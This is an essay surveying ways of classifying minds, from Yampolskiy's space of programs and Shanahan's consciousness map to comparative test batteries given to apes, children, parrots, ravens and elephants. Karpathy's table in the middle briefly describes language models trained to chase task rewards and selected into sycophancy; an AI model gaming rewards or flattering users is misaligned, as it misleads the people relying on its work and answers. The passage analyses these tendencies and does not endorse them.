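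Area raises the same difficulty, because it depends on how we weight minds. If every string of up to *n* bits counts equally, just over half the space consists of strings with exactly *n* bits, so the longest programs dominate. If a program's weight falls to a quarter with each extra bit, the total weight at each length is half that of the length before, so short programs dominate. If we weight minds by how likely people are to build them, systems trained on human writing might fill much of the diagram. Yudkowsky is surely right that humans are a narrow sample, since they share a recent ancestry, but the diagram doesn't show how far the nearest AI is from them.

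The Czech scientist Ivan Havel, whom Yampolskiy also quotes, proposed an "intelligence space" with an axis for every conceivable ability, including unknown ones. Some axes have numerical scales, some only an order from worse to better, and some only "yes" and "no". We could check whether one mind matches or beats another on every axis, but to measure the distance between them we would have to decide, for example, how much memory is equivalent to being able to use language.

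### Minds as software

Before mapping the space of minds, Yampolskiy gives every mind a number. He argues that if materialism is true, accurate software simulations of human and animal minds are possible. Those simulations would be programs, as AI systems are, so the space of minds is the space of programs that show intelligence when suitably embodied. A computer stores each program as a string of ones and zeros, which is also a number.

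He then argues that there are infinitely many minds:

1. Two minds are different if they differ in even one fact that they know.
2. Take a mind whose favourite number is *N*, copy it, and change the favourite number to *N* + 1. The copy is a new mind.
3. This step can go on forever, so there is no last mind.
4. Each mind corresponds to a whole number, so the infinity is countable, meaning that the minds could be put in a numbered list.

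A second version of the argument, which doesn't depend on knowledge, adds a delay after each step of a mind's computation. The delay is one nanosecond for the first mind, two for the second, and so on.

The conclusion follows if we accept the first premise, but under that premise even a very small difference makes a different mind. A person who learns a new phone number becomes a different mind, and Yampolskiy allows that learning might have this effect. A taxonomy would more naturally treat all the minds in step 2 as one kind. An infinite number of minds would also require unlimited storage, because a memory of *m* bits has only 2ᵐ possible states and so can't represent infinitely many different favourite numbers. Yampolskiy says that embodied minds may have a maximum size, set by the physical limits of computation. If they do, the number of digital minds that could ever run may be finite,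 though enormous.

Numbering the minds doesn't sort them, either. Yampolskiy describes a procedure that goes through the whole numbers, tests whether each one encodes a mind, and keeps those that do. The test is the difficult part, because Rice's theorem (1953) rules out any general method for deciding whether an arbitrary program has a given non-trivial property of behaviour. Yampolskiy suggests putting a time limit on the test. But if the test involves running the program, any fixed limit will reject all but finitely many of the slowed-down minds in his second argument.

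We can learn little about a mind from its number. Programs 1,000,000 and 1,000,001 may do completely different things, whereas neighbours in a morphospace are at least similar in the properties on its axes. Yampolskiy also argues that humans can never fully understand some minds, because a human brain has finitely many states and some minds have more. This holds if understanding a mind means representing each of its states, but in the ordinary sense we can understand a program that counts to a trillion without picturing every number.

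Equating minds with software also leaves out the body and surroundings. Yampolskiy says that "a string is not a mind" and assumes that a machine is available to run it. For an ant, most of what matters lies in the body and surroundings that this assumption takes for granted. The same control program would produce a competent forager in one body and a helpless one in another. The scientist Ben Goertzel, in a classification that Yampolskiy reprints, sorts minds by whether they control one body, several, a changing number or none. Yampolskiy also grants that one person may be different minds when sober, drunk or starving, although the design and knowledge stay the same.

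### Sorting by origin

Yampolskiy's survey also includes a classification of minds by where their designs came from. A mind may have evolved, been designed deliberately, or been copied from an existing one. He adds the "Boltzmann brain", a complete mind that appears through a chance arrangement of particles. Rosenbloom (2023), in *Defining and Explorting the Intelligence Space*, uses a simpler division into natural beings, which evolve and develop; artificial beings, which natural beings create; and hybrids of the two.

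Large language models fit these categories poorly because they are partly designed, partly the product of something like selection, and partly copies. Engineers design the structure of the network, but an automatic training process sets the billions of numbers inside it by making the model imitate text that people wrote.

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, offers a finer classification. *Animals vs Ghosts* (Karpathy, 2025) was a response to an interview with Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, the method by which a system learns from rewards. Karpathy called language models "ghosts" and described them as "a kind of statistical distillation of humanity's documents" (quoted in the blog post *speaking with ghosts*, by lnebres). In an interview later that month, he gave the example of zebras, which can walk as soon as they are born. According to *Notes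 on Dwarkesh-Karpathy* (Khire, 2026), he said that this is not reinforcement learning, because evolution has somehow encoded the settings of the zebra's neural network in its DNA.

In November 2025 Karpathy, in *The space of minds*, set out the pressures that he thinks shaped each kind of intelligence.

| Kind of mind | Pressure | What Karpathy thinks it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Animals | Keeping a body alive in a dangerous world | A continuous self and a drive for self-preservation |
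| Animals | Natural selection | Drives for power, status and reproduction; fear, anger and disgust |
| Animals | Social life | Understanding of other minds, bonding and alliances |
| Animals | Balancing exploration against using what is known | Curiosity, play and models of the world |
| Language models | Imitating human text | An ability to imitate any part of the training data |
| Language models | Reinforcement learning on sets of problems | A tendency to guess what the task is and collect its reward |
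| Language models | Selection for versions that keep users coming back | Sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear |
| Language models | Training that covers some tasks far better than others | Uneven, "jagged" abilities |

Karpathy also lists differences in material, learning method and everyday operation, such as that an animal keeps learning while a language model starts each session from fixed weights. He considers the pressures more important because they determine how each kind of mind develops in the long run. He concludes that "commercial evolution" shapes language models much more than biological evolution does.

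### Whether origin predicts ability

Karpathy expects people who understand these pressures to be better at predicting what language models will do. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) supports this. It treats a language model doing mathematics as a next-word predictor that someone is using to solve problems, and explains some of the model's failures as conflicts between the two jobs. On this view, a model should have more trouble when the correct answer is an unlikely piece of text, which someone who thought of it as a calculator would have no reason to expect.

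Karpathy's examples are weaker evidence, because he wrote his list after seeing how the models behave. Sycophancy fits selection by user approval. But he also says that models struggled to count the letter "r" in "strawberry" because failing at a task doesn't kill them. A more direct explanation is that most models receive text in chunks of several letters rather than letter by letter. An engineer could change this design without changing any of the selection pressures.

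Different origins can also lead to similar abilities. *Learning to Learn a Language* (2026) describes a model trained only on artificial sequences that shared some statistical features of real text, such as a few very common symbols and many rare ones. When given natural language, the model picked up enough of its patterns from the input to predict what came next. A model can therefore gain this ability without being trained to imitate human writing. The training was not completely independent of human writing, since the researchers used their knowledge of natural text to design the sequences. Predicting text is also a much more limited ability than holding a conversation.

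Linguists and psychologists also disagree about whether language models learn language as people do. Bowers (2025), in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, argues that the models lack the inbuilt biases that let infants learn quickly. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) replies to the charge that what models learn is "irreducibly alien", and cites work finding unexpected parallels between the models' architecture and theories of human working memory. It concedes that convergence might be possible in theory but not happen in practice.

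Bowers's point about speed seems strong to me as a claim about learning, but it doesn't show that the finished abilities differ.

 

A modern language model trains on tens of trillions of words or word fragments, far more than any child hears, yet both can learn to write fluent English. A mind's origin may therefore be a better guide to how it acquires an ability, and to where it will fail, than to which abilities it has.

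Origins also vary within Karpathy's two groups. Sloman distinguishes species born with most of their competences, such as zebras, from species that build theirs up through exploration, though both kinds evolved. People have bred dogs partly for friendliness, a pressure rather like selection by user approval. Language models may change as well. Zvi reports in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy* that Karpathy wants to make his ghosts more animal-like over time.

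### Whether origin avoids the human standard

A clear advantage of sorting by origin is that nobody has to score a mind against a human. People appear throughout the language-model half of Karpathy's table, as writers, users and customers, but they appear as causes, since human text shaped these systems just as predators shaped zebras.

Karpathy's account of animals is more open to criticism. He treats animal intelligence as a single point, "or a little cloud", and gives it drives for status, dominance and alliances. These drives fit chimpanzees and humans much better than octopuses, most of which live alone, or worker ants, most of which never reproduce. Sloman's 1984 paper began from the differences between humans, chimpanzees, dogs and mice, which Karpathy's two-way division leaves out.

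Whether a mind counts as "jagged" also depends on which tasks are chosen. Karpathy argues that animals face more pressure towards general intelligence because, for them, failing at any task means death. That can only be true of tasks in an animal's own niche, since a zebra can't count the letters in a word either and isn't harmed by it. A zebra would fail nearly every school exam, but a language model would fail nearly every task drawn from a zebra's life. Someone has to choose the tasks before calling either one more general, and the history of how each mind arose doesn't determine that choice.

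## Maps drawn openly from the human point of view

Some researchers make the human standard explicit instead of trying to avoid it. They ask how much a mind resembles a human one, or how human observers judge it, and label their results accordingly.

### Shanahan's two axes

Murray Shanahan, a cognitive roboticist at Imperial College London and Google DeepMind, drew a map of this kind in "Conscious Exotica", an essay that the magazine Aeon published in October 2016. One axis is how human-like a being's behaviour is. The other is its capacity for consciousness. In outline, the map looks like this:

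| Being | Human-likeness | Capacity for consciousness |
|---|---|---|
| Brick | None | None |
| Machines of 2016 | Low | None |
| Non-human animals | Low to fairly high | Low to fairly high, roughly in step |
| Humans | High | High |
| Imagined human-like AI without consciousness | High | None |
| Imagined "conscious exotica", such as some aliens | Low | Substantial |

The second axis, capacity for consciousness, depends partly on humans, because it measures how well a set of human words fits a being. *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (Shanahan, 2024) treats consciousness as a cloud of concepts that includes wakefulness, attention, sensation and emotion. A being has the capacity for consciousness to the extent that this vocabulary applies to it.

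Shanahan rejects the idea, which many people find plausible, that a mind could be conscious in a way no human could ever detect. His argument draws on the later work of the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein. On this view, a word has a meaning only if a community can check whether people are using it correctly, and people can check only what is public. For words like "pain" and "awareness", that means behaviour, bodies and brains. If nothing public could ever bear on whether a being is conscious, the word "conscious" does not describe a hidden fact about it.

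Shanahan's practical test is whether people could "engineer an encounter" with the being, meaning interact with it in a shared world, guided by the purposes they can discern in its behaviour. With an octopus, this takes only a wetsuit and scuba gear. People came to see octopuses as conscious by watching them and studying their nervous systems, without first having to experience what an octopus experiences. In 2022, a British law recognised octopuses as sentient.

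His harder example is a featureless white cube that astronauts find on the Moon. Scientists discover that the heat patterns inside it are a computation. They work out that one part simulates a world of objects and another controls one of those objects as if it were a body. Engineers then add an object to the simulated world and steer it themselves. People can now investigate the agent in the cube much as they would an octopus, though none of this shows that the agent is conscious.

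If a being's behaviour remained unintelligible despite everyone's best efforts, Shanahan would say that the language of consciousness doesn't apply to it. The region of his map where human-likeness is very low and consciousness is above zero must therefore be empty, and he calls it the "void of inscrutability". An engineer might fill the gaps in Solé and colleagues' diagrams by building the missing combinations, but no discovery could fill Shanahan's void, because anyone who found good evidence of consciousness in a very strange being would already have begun to make sense of it.

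Other writers assume that there is a fact to discover. In *AI and Consciousness* (2026), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues that we don't know whether AI will soon be conscious, and won't know before we have made thousands or millions of AI systems whose consciousness is disputed. Seth's *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025) attributes the lack of a definitive answer to disagreement about which conditions are sufficient for consciousness. Both positions make most sense if there is a fact about whether an AI is conscious.

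Suppose scientists study a being for fifty years without understanding it, then succeed, and come to regard it as conscious. Most people would say it had been conscious all along. Shanahan can agree, as long as his void contains only beings that humans could never understand. But then nobody can be sure that a particular being belongs there, because the next attempt to understand it might succeed. Which beings belong in the void also depends on who is investigating. A more capable AI might understand a being that humans can't, and the only reason to use human understanding as the test is that "consciousness" is a human word.

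### The revision for language models

Large language models are hard to place on a single axis of human-likeness. They converse much as people do, but Shanahan describes what goes on underneath as "radically exotic". A model assigns probabilities to possible next words and picks among them partly at random, so at any point in a conversation many characters are consistent with what it has written. He describes the model as playing all of them at once. A user can also return to an earlier point in the conversation and get a different continuation, which nobody can do with a person.

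For this reason Shanahan thinks that to call such a system conscious is "to teeter on the edge of the void of inscrutability", however human its behaviour. On the 2016 map, a system that behaves like a human couldn't be near the void, because the void is at the opposite end of the human-likeness axis. Separate axes for behaviour and mechanism could fix this, but Shanahan doesn't add them, and by 2024 he was calling the idea of plotting minds in this way foolish.

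The consciousness axis has a similar problem, because a single score can't show which aspects of consciousness a system has. In a 2018 talk for Edge, Shanahan pointed out that aspects that occur together in humans might occur separately in machines. An AI might be aware of its surroundings but feel no emotion and be unable to suffer.

The 2024 paper keeps the test of an encounter. Under this test, a chatbot that only exchanges text is not a candidate for consciousness, because it doesn't share a world with its users. Giving it images, memory or software tools doesn't change this. Putting the model in a robot would make it a candidate, and so would giving it a body in a virtual world that people can enter, provided it pursued its goals among the objects there and coped when people interfered.

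A brain kept alive in a vat is an obvious counterexample, since it seems able to think without a body. Shanahan replies that someone could in principle reconnect the brain to its body, so an encounter remains possible. It isn't clear why the same reasoning shouldn't apply to a chatbot, which someone could in principle connect to a robot. He might answer that the brain once had a body and the chatbot never did, but then a system's history would matter as well as the possibility of encountering it. He accepts that some cases are borderline, such as a phone assistant that sees and hears what its user does but can't move by itself.

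Even for a candidate, whether it is conscious remains an open question. People might at first treat an embodied model as conscious and later stop, like someone who hears a scream and then finds that it was a recording. Or they might discover mechanisms in it that serve the same functions as those in a brain. Shanahan thinks people will most likely use language in new ways to describe such systems. In his next paper on the subject, *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025), he tries to imagine how time and selfhood would appear to a disembodied AI, and finds that the language of consciousness can barely describe it.

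### How people perceive minds

In 2007 the psychologists Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner published a map of minds in *Science* that used humans as judges rather than as the reference point. "Dimensions of Mind Perception" reported an online survey about 13 characters, including a fetus, a baby, a young girl, adults, a man in a vegetative state, a dead woman, a frog, a dog, a chimpanzee, God, a robot and the respondents themselves.

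Each survey asked respondents to compare all 78 possible pairs of characters on one question, such as which of the two was more capable of feeling pain, using a five-point scale. Eighteen surveys covered mental capacities. Others asked for personal judgements, such as which character would deserve more punishment for causing a death. The researchers analysed about 2,400 completed surveys from volunteers, who were not a representative sample of any population.

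They averaged the ratings for each character and used factor analysis, a method that looks for a few underlying dimensions behind many correlated scores, to find two dimensions. "Experience" covered eleven capacities, including hunger, fear, pain and consciousness, and accounted for 88% of the variation. "Agency" covered seven, including self-control, memory, planning and thought, and accounted for 8%. Respondents rated adult humans high on both. They gave the baby and the dog much more experience than agency, God a great deal of agency but little experience, and the robot some agency and almost no experience. They were most reluctant to harm characters they rated high in experience and most willing to punish those they rated high in agency.

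The map shows what respondents believed about these minds. Nobody tested the frog or the robot, and respondents saw only pictures and short descriptions. They could place God on the map whether or not God exists. If a documentary persuaded everyone that frogs suffer terribly, the frog would move along the experience axis even though frogs themselves were the same as before.

The number of factors also depends on which characters and capacities the researchers chose. Thirteen characters are very few for a factor analysis, and including an ant colony or a company might have produced a third factor. One factor accounted for 88% of the variation, so the respondents mostly thought of mental capacities as rising and falling together, apart from exceptions like God and the robot. This suggests why the ladder of nature has lasted so long, though the survey did not test whether real abilities rise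 and fall together.

### Familiar and strange intelligence

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) build on the philosopher Susan Schneider's criticism of the single-scale view of AI, which they call the linear model. On this view, AI begins as "narrow" systems with one skill, reaches artificial general intelligence (AGI) at about the human level, and then passes that level to become superintelligence. "Linear" refers to the ranking, not the speed of progress.

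They object to "human-level" as a point on this scale for three reasons. It shifts, as when people stopped treating chess as a mark of high intelligence once machines had mastered it. It is vague, because nobody knows how to weigh one set of strengths and weaknesses against another. It is also arguably unprincipled, since apes presumably have general intelligence too, but nobody makes them the standard.

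Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that a measurable general ability underlies all the others, although such an ability would solve much of this problem. Seeing objects in a cluttered room takes very complex processing, but it does not obviously draw on the same ability as solving verbal puzzles or grasping a cup. IQ scores may correlate with wider abilities in humans, but a language model with a high score may lack those abilities.

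One definition of intelligence is the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. By this definition, an intelligence is more general if it can achieve a wider range of goals in a wider range of environments. Humans do badly over most of that range, which includes the deep sea, the Earth's crust and interstellar space. Judging a language model by putting its server in a desert without power would be as unfair as a dolphin judging humans by their ability to echolocate.

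Chilson and Schwitzgebel call trying to list all the goals and environments and weight them fairly "either hopeless" or liable to produce many equally plausible but arbitrary composites. A system might score 3.56 for intelligence under one model and very differently under another that is about as reasonable.

This argument is convincing against precise scores but less so against any ranking at all, since some rankings hold under every plausible weighting of abilities. Chilson and Schwitzgebel grant that chess programs are narrower than humans "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness". They think that abilities often correlate only weakly, which would make such clear rankings rarer, and cite research on animals and on human skills. They give less evidence about how abilities correlate across AI systems, which a forecaster of AI progress would most want to know.

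They replace the scale with a similarity relation. An intelligence is "familiar" to the degree that it thinks like us, and otherwise "strange". It can be outwardly familiar, by acting as we do on tasks that need intelligence, or inwardly familiar, by using the same mechanisms. They admit that the terms are anthropocentric but consider that better than "false objectivity". They also ask who "we" are, since a typical hunter-gatherer's intelligence will be less familiar to a Western student than a neighbour's. Low familiarity means only that a mind is unlike the chosen group, not that it is worse.

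The terms also change how one should read an AI's mistakes. Neither an absurd error nor a brilliant result proves how broad a system's abilities are. Image classifiers can give absurd answers when a photograph is altered in small ways that people don't notice, and critics have taken this as proof that such systems understand nothing. But Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite a 2019 study by Ilyas and colleagues, who found that classifiers respond consistently to real features of the data that people can't see. Optical illusions fool people just as reliably, and nobody concludes that humans lack general intelligence.

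But "familiar" brings back the problem it was supposed to avoid. Minds can resemble ours in their speed, their shortcuts, how they check for errors and what they have learned, so calling one mind more familiar overall means deciding how much each of these matters. The paper calls AI the strangest intelligence we have yet met, stranger than an octopus. That is plausible if we compare mechanisms, but a system that can discuss a novel or draft a contract surely behaves more like us than an octopus does.

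### An uneven profile in research work

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November with the subtitle *The jagged frontier*, measures how well the company's coding agents do research tasks. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these estimates of how often agents succeeded without human help:

| Task | Period in 2026 | Success rate |
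|---|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs for problems | 1 August to 18 October | 79% |
| Writing code for running and serving models | 1 August to 18 October | 25% |
| Tasks that would take a person two to four hours | March; October | 23%; 46% |
| Tasks that would take a person four to eight hours | March; October | 13%; 35% |

A single score would hide most of the difference between the two tasks. If monitoring counts for three quarters of the total and serving code for one quarter, the agents score 65.5%. If the weights are reversed, they score 38.5%. A manager deciding what to delegate needs the two separate figures. Although success rates are rising quickly, OpenAI describes humans as "still central to AI development" (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*).

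The profile is less clearly strange in Chilson and Schwitzgebel's sense. The estimates don't include human success rates for the same tasks, and people, like the agents, may find it easier to watch a training run than to write serving code. The agents also did worse on tasks that take people longer, so human effort was some guide to which tasks were hard for the agents. The rise since March is hard to interpret because, according to EconoTimes, OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over.

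### Two minds equally far from humans

An openly human scale makes clear what it measures, but it shows very little about how two non-human minds differ from each other. Suppose we give minds invented scores from 0 to 10 for reasoning with text and for handling objects, and measure the straight-line distance between them.

| | Reasoning with text | Handling objects | Distance from human | Distance from A |
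|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| A | 9 | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 8 | 5 | 10 |
| C | 8 | 1 | 5 | 1.4 |

Minds A, B and C are all equally strange to a human, but A and C are nearly the same, while A and B are opposites. In general, two minds that are each at a distance *d* from humans can be anything from 0 to 2*d* apart. If there are many dimensions and the two minds differ from humans in random directions, they will usually be about 1.4*d* apart, further from each other than from us.

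A map drawn from the human point of view may group octopuses and language models together as strange, even though they resemble humans in different ways. As Chilson and Schwitzgebel note, humans share with octopuses the life of an embodied animal that has to find its way, eat and mate. Humans share language with language models. Octopuses and language models have neither of these in common.

Shanahan's second axis would separate two such minds only if they differed in their capacity for consciousness. The 2007 survey makes more distinctions, such as between a robot and a frog, but only on traits that its human judges thought they could see.

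A better remedy is to add reference points. On a two-dimensional map, the distances from any three minds that are not in a straight line fix a fourth mind's position, and each extra dimension requires one more reference mind. Researchers could measure how octopus-like or ant-like a system is as well as how human-like, which would make humans one landmark among several. But to compute these distances, they would still need common units for different abilities, as with Havel's intelligence space.

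## Comparing species with a common set of tests

Comparative psychologists have looked for common units by giving several species the same tasks and counting correct responses. The best-known attempt is the Primate Cognition Test Battery, a set of 16 tasks that Herrmann, Call and colleagues gave to chimpanzees, orangutans and human children in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007).

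Herrmann and colleagues wanted to know why humans can do so much that other apes can't. If humans simply have more general intelligence, children should outdo apes by a similar amount on every kind of task. The researchers instead favoured the "cultural intelligence hypothesis", which holds that humans evolved special skills for communicating with and learning from other people, and acquire most of their other advantages later through culture. In that case, very young children should be ahead only on social tasks.

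### The battery and its scores

The participants were 106 chimpanzees from African sanctuaries, 32 orangutans from a care centre in Indonesia, and 105 German children aged two and a half. The children had been talking for about a year but were years away from school. Each participant did all 16 tasks, which took three to five hours in total over several days.

Most of the ten physical tasks involved finding a hidden reward, for example after the experimenter had moved it or shaken its container. In others, participants had to judge quantities or use a stick to reach food. In the six social tasks, they had to copy a demonstrated solution, use or produce gestures, follow someone's gaze, or work out what a person was trying and failing to do. "Theory of mind" in the table means understanding what others perceive, want or know.

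| Scale | Number of tasks | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space | 4 | 71% | 71% | 60% |
| Quantities | 2 | 67% | 68% | 63% |
| Causality | 4 | 65% | 66% | 55% |
| Social learning | 1 | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Communication | 3 | 72% | 57% | 55% |
| Theory of mind | 2 | 65% | 40% | 36% |

Children and chimpanzees both averaged 68% on the physical scales. On the social scales, children averaged 74% and chimpanzees 36%. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that the results strongly supported the cultural intelligence hypothesis and gave no support to the idea that humans differ from apes only in general intelligence.

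Both parts of this result depend heavily on single tasks. The social average weights its three scales equally, and one of them, social learning, consists of a single task with three trials. That task accounts for about two thirds of the gap between children and chimpanzees. Without it, children would still lead, but by about 20 percentage points instead of 38.

The tie on physical tasks depends on the stick task, which each participant had only one chance to try. In that task, 74% of chimpanzees and 23% of children succeeded. On the three other causality tasks, children averaged 80% and chimpanzees 63%. Without the stick task, children lead on the physical scales as well, by about five points. Herrmann and colleagues noticed the children's advantage on the three other causality tasks, and allowed that humans might be distinguished by an understanding of hidden causes in general, including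 other people's mental states.

Guessing also shrinks the differences between species' scores. If an animal knows the answer on a share *k* of trials and guesses on the rest with a chance *c* of being right, it will score *k* + (1 − *k*)*c* on average. With two cups to choose from, *c* is one half, so the difference in scores is half the difference in knowledge. Chimpanzees scored 63% and children 84% at finding food from social cues such as pointing. Under this simple model, chimpanzees understood the cue on 26% of trials and children on 68%, so correcting for guessing widens the gap from 21 to 42 percentage points.

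The table also shows that dominance can depend on how finely we divide the tests. Children score higher than orangutans on all six scales, so they dominate orangutans. But orangutans did better than children with the stick, by 38% to 23%, so children no longer dominate if we compare the 16 tasks separately.

### From monkeys to ravens

Researchers have since given all or part of the battery to many other species. *Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals* lists ten more kinds of primate, including bonobos, gibbons, baboons and lemurs. In *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012) tested 18 macaques and baboons and were surprised that the monkeys' results were largely comparable to apes'. Chimpanzees did better than macaques only at spatial tasks and tool use. Either the large difference in brain size between monkeys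 and apes matters less than people assume, or the battery doesn't measure the abilities that larger brains support.

Birds are a harder test because their ancestors separated from those of mammals about 300 million years ago. *Primate cognition test battery in parrots* (Krasheninnikova, Berardi and colleagues, 2019) reports results for four species. The 37 birds were 29 macaws of three species and eight African grey parrots, according to *Recent developments in parrot cognition*. The parrots mostly performed at chance level, yet they did significantly worse than the previously tested primates on only one scale.

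These two findings are compatible only because the primates were also not far above chance on some tasks and small samples can hide real differences. If a parrot and a chimpanzee both fail to understand a task, their similar scores are not evidence of similar abilities. Krasheninnikova and colleagues doubted that the scores reflected what parrots can do, and questioned whether the battery is suitable for comparing distantly related species.

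Ravens did much better. In *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*, Pika, Sima and colleagues (2020) adapted 15 of the tasks for birds that choose with their beaks. They tested eight ravens at 4, 8, 12 and 16 months old, though one stopped taking part during the second round. The ravens performed about as well as chimpanzees and orangutans except on spatial tasks, where they did worse. Their scores hardly changed with age, which Pika and colleagues took as a sign that ravens develop very quickly.

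The study tested only eight ravens, from four families, so it could have missed a fairly large difference between ravens and apes. Ravens could also match the apes at social learning without doing well, since chimpanzees and orangutans copied the demonstration in 10% of trials or fewer.

The ravens' weakness at spatial tasks is surprising because wild ravens hide food and find it again. Pika and colleagues suggest that the birds may have seen the experimenter as a rival for the food. The contrast with parrots is also surprising, because a review of research on both groups, *Birds of a feather?* (Lambert, Jacobs and colleagues, 2019), found that they perform similarly on a range of cognitive tasks. One possible explanation is that the two people who tested the ravens had raised them by hand, while none of the fourteen who tested the parrots had hand-raised those birds. If so, the battery partly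 measured the relationship between a bird and its tester.

### Differences between the groups other than species

The primatologist Frans de Waal made a similar objection to the original study in *Comparing Social Skills of Children and Apes*, a letter to *Science* written with Boesch and Horner (2008). They argued that the method handicapped apes specifically on social tasks. The children had testers of their own species, sat on or beside a parent, and received spoken instructions. The apes were alone and confined, and had to read the social signals of another species.

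Herrmann and colleagues replied that most of these differences affected physical and social tasks equally, and so couldn't explain why apes did badly only on the social ones. The exception was the tester's species. They said that, where possible, they had chosen tasks on which earlier research had found that apes do about as well with humans as with other apes. They had also measured how readily each participant approached new people and objects. The children were shyer than the apes, and within each species boldness didn't predict social scores.

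The evidence about boldness counters the suggestion that the apes were ill at ease, but it can't rule out the effects of upbringing. If none of the apes had much experience of human pointing, they could all do badly at understanding it, however bold they were. Leavens, Bard and Hopkins (2017), in *The mismeasure of ape social cognition*, made this the centre of a broader criticism. They checked nine studies that had claimed a human advantage in social understanding, including the 2007 one, for confounds, which are differences between the groups, other than species, that could explain the result.

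| Possible confound | Difference in the 2007 study |
|---|---|
| Testing environment | Children in a laboratory with a parent; apes in a familiar room, often behind mesh |
| Earlier experience | Children had grown up with human gestures; apes had lived in sanctuaries |
| Choice of participants | Children from families in a German city; apes from whichever captive groups were available |
| Procedure | Testing on 5 days over two weeks for children; about 8 consecutive days for apes |
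| Age | Children about 2.5 years; apes 3 to 21 years |

Some of these differences seem minor. For example, the children also faced the experimenter through a plastic window, so a barrier alone can't explain much of their advantage. Earlier experience is a more serious problem. Unlike confinement, it should matter much more for pointing and copying than for following a reward under a moving cup, so it could produce the pattern that Herrmann and colleagues found.

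Leavens and colleagues support this with data from an earlier experiment in which children did better than a group of apes at using pointing to find hidden objects. Two of the apes, an orangutan called Chantek and a chimpanzee called Erika, had grown up among people, and Leavens found that these two did about as well as the children. Two animals are a very small sample, but in 2011 Russell and colleagues gave similar tasks to several apes raised with rich human communication. These apes outperformed apes raised in ordinary captivity, especially at communication, and scored similarly to the children in the 2007 study.

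Differences in procedure can also affect how species compare. In one study, infants were less than two metres from a toy they couldn't reach, and about half pointed at it from where they were. The apes' food was six metres away, and all of them walked up to it before gesturing. When Leavens and colleagues tested 166 chimpanzees with food at a distance more like the infants', about half gestured from a distance.

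Tomasello and Call (2008) defended the research in *Assessing the Validity of Ape-Human Comparisons*, partly by arguing that there was no evidence that captive apes have fewer cognitive skills than wild ones, and some evidence that apes raised by humans have more. This weakens the charge that captivity dulls apes, but it also supports Leavens's point that upbringing affects scores.

Michael Tomasello, a psychologist who took part in the 2007 study, gives a better reply in *Great Apes and Human Development* (2018), based on control conditions. The same apes can fail a test about false beliefs but pass one about what someone knows, with the same experimenter and set-up. If discomfort with humans were the cause, they should have failed both. This comparison works well for showing that an ape finds one task harder than another, but it is less useful against an explanation based on experience,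 because experience could also affect one task more than another.

Tomasello's own experiments show how much the format of a test can matter. In his team's early experiments, a human tried to help apes find food, and the apes mostly failed to take account of what the human knew. The team then had chimpanzees compete with one another for food, some of which was hidden from the dominant animal by a barrier. The subordinate chimpanzees could tell what the dominant one had seen. The apes had seemed to lack this ability because the earlier tests didn't put them in a situation where they would use it.

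### An elephant with a cube and a chimpanzee with numbers

Earlier studies had found no sign that elephants solve problems by insight, which researchers usually take to mean reaching a solution without visible trial and error. Foerder, Galloway and colleagues (2011), in *Insightful Problem Solving in an Asian Elephant*, hung food out of reach of three Asian elephants and gave them sticks and other objects. None used a stick to get the food, but a seven-year-old male moved a large plastic cube under it, stood on the cube and reached up. He later fetched the cube from various places and used it to reach other things.

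The stick was probably a poor choice of tool for an elephant. An elephant both smells and grasps with its trunk, so holding a stick makes it harder to smell and feel for food. A chimpanzee can hold a stick while watching what it is doing. If a test had offered only sticks, chimpanzees would have passed and elephants would have failed, and a reader might have concluded that elephants can't solve this kind of problem.

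Only one of the three elephants in the experiment found the solution, and *The irreconcilability of insight* shows that researchers define "insight" in different ways, so we can't be sure what went on in his mind. But his success is enough to show that an elephant can solve the problem, and the other two may have been able to solve it even though they didn't.

Humans can also be at a disadvantage. In 2007 Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa of Kyoto University reported on Ayumu, a young chimpanzee who had learned to touch the numerals 1 to 9 on a screen in order. In the hardest version of their memory test, five numerals appeared for about a fifth of a second before white squares covered them. The test was to touch the squares in the order of the hidden numerals. Ayumu got about 80% of trials right, and university students about 40%. Many people took this to show that young chimpanzees have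 a better memory than humans, perhaps a photographic one.

Ayumu had practised extensively, but the students had not. In 2009 Alan Silberberg and David Kearns trained two people on the task, and they matched his accuracy. A year later Peter Cook and Margaret Wilson reported that two students outperformed him after practice. Ayumu's score therefore doesn't show that chimpanzees have a kind of memory that humans lack.

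Leavens and colleagues found the same problem in ape studies, except that there the children had more practice. Anyone who doubts for that reason that apes are worse at understanding pointing should also doubt that chimpanzees have better memories than humans. Human baselines can mislead too, because the same students can do far worse than a chimpanzee or better than one, depending on how long they have practised.

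### Macphail's null hypothesis and Buckner's anthropofabulation

Doubts of this kind led Macphail to conclude that experiments had found no difference in intellect among non-human vertebrates. An animal may fail a test because it can't see the stimulus clearly, finds the response awkward or doesn't want the reward. Macphail called these "contextual variables" and argued that no experiment had ruled them out well enough, so researchers should keep the null hypothesis of no difference.

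Bitterman had earlier proposed a way to deal with such variables. Nobody can make a fish and a rat equally hungry, but researchers can test each at many levels of hunger. If the fish fails at every level, hunger probably isn't the reason. Foerder and colleagues did something similar by offering different objects. If they had hung the food in ten ways and provided every kind of tool, failure would have been much better evidence that elephants can't solve the problem.

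Macphail's hypothesis is a useful discipline for researchers but a weak description of animals. It is very hard to refute, because a defender can always attribute a difference in performance to another variable that nobody has tested. Failing to prove that a goldfish and a chimpanzee differ in intellect also doesn't prove that they are the same. Most of us would strongly doubt that they are, even if we couldn't name the decisive experiment.

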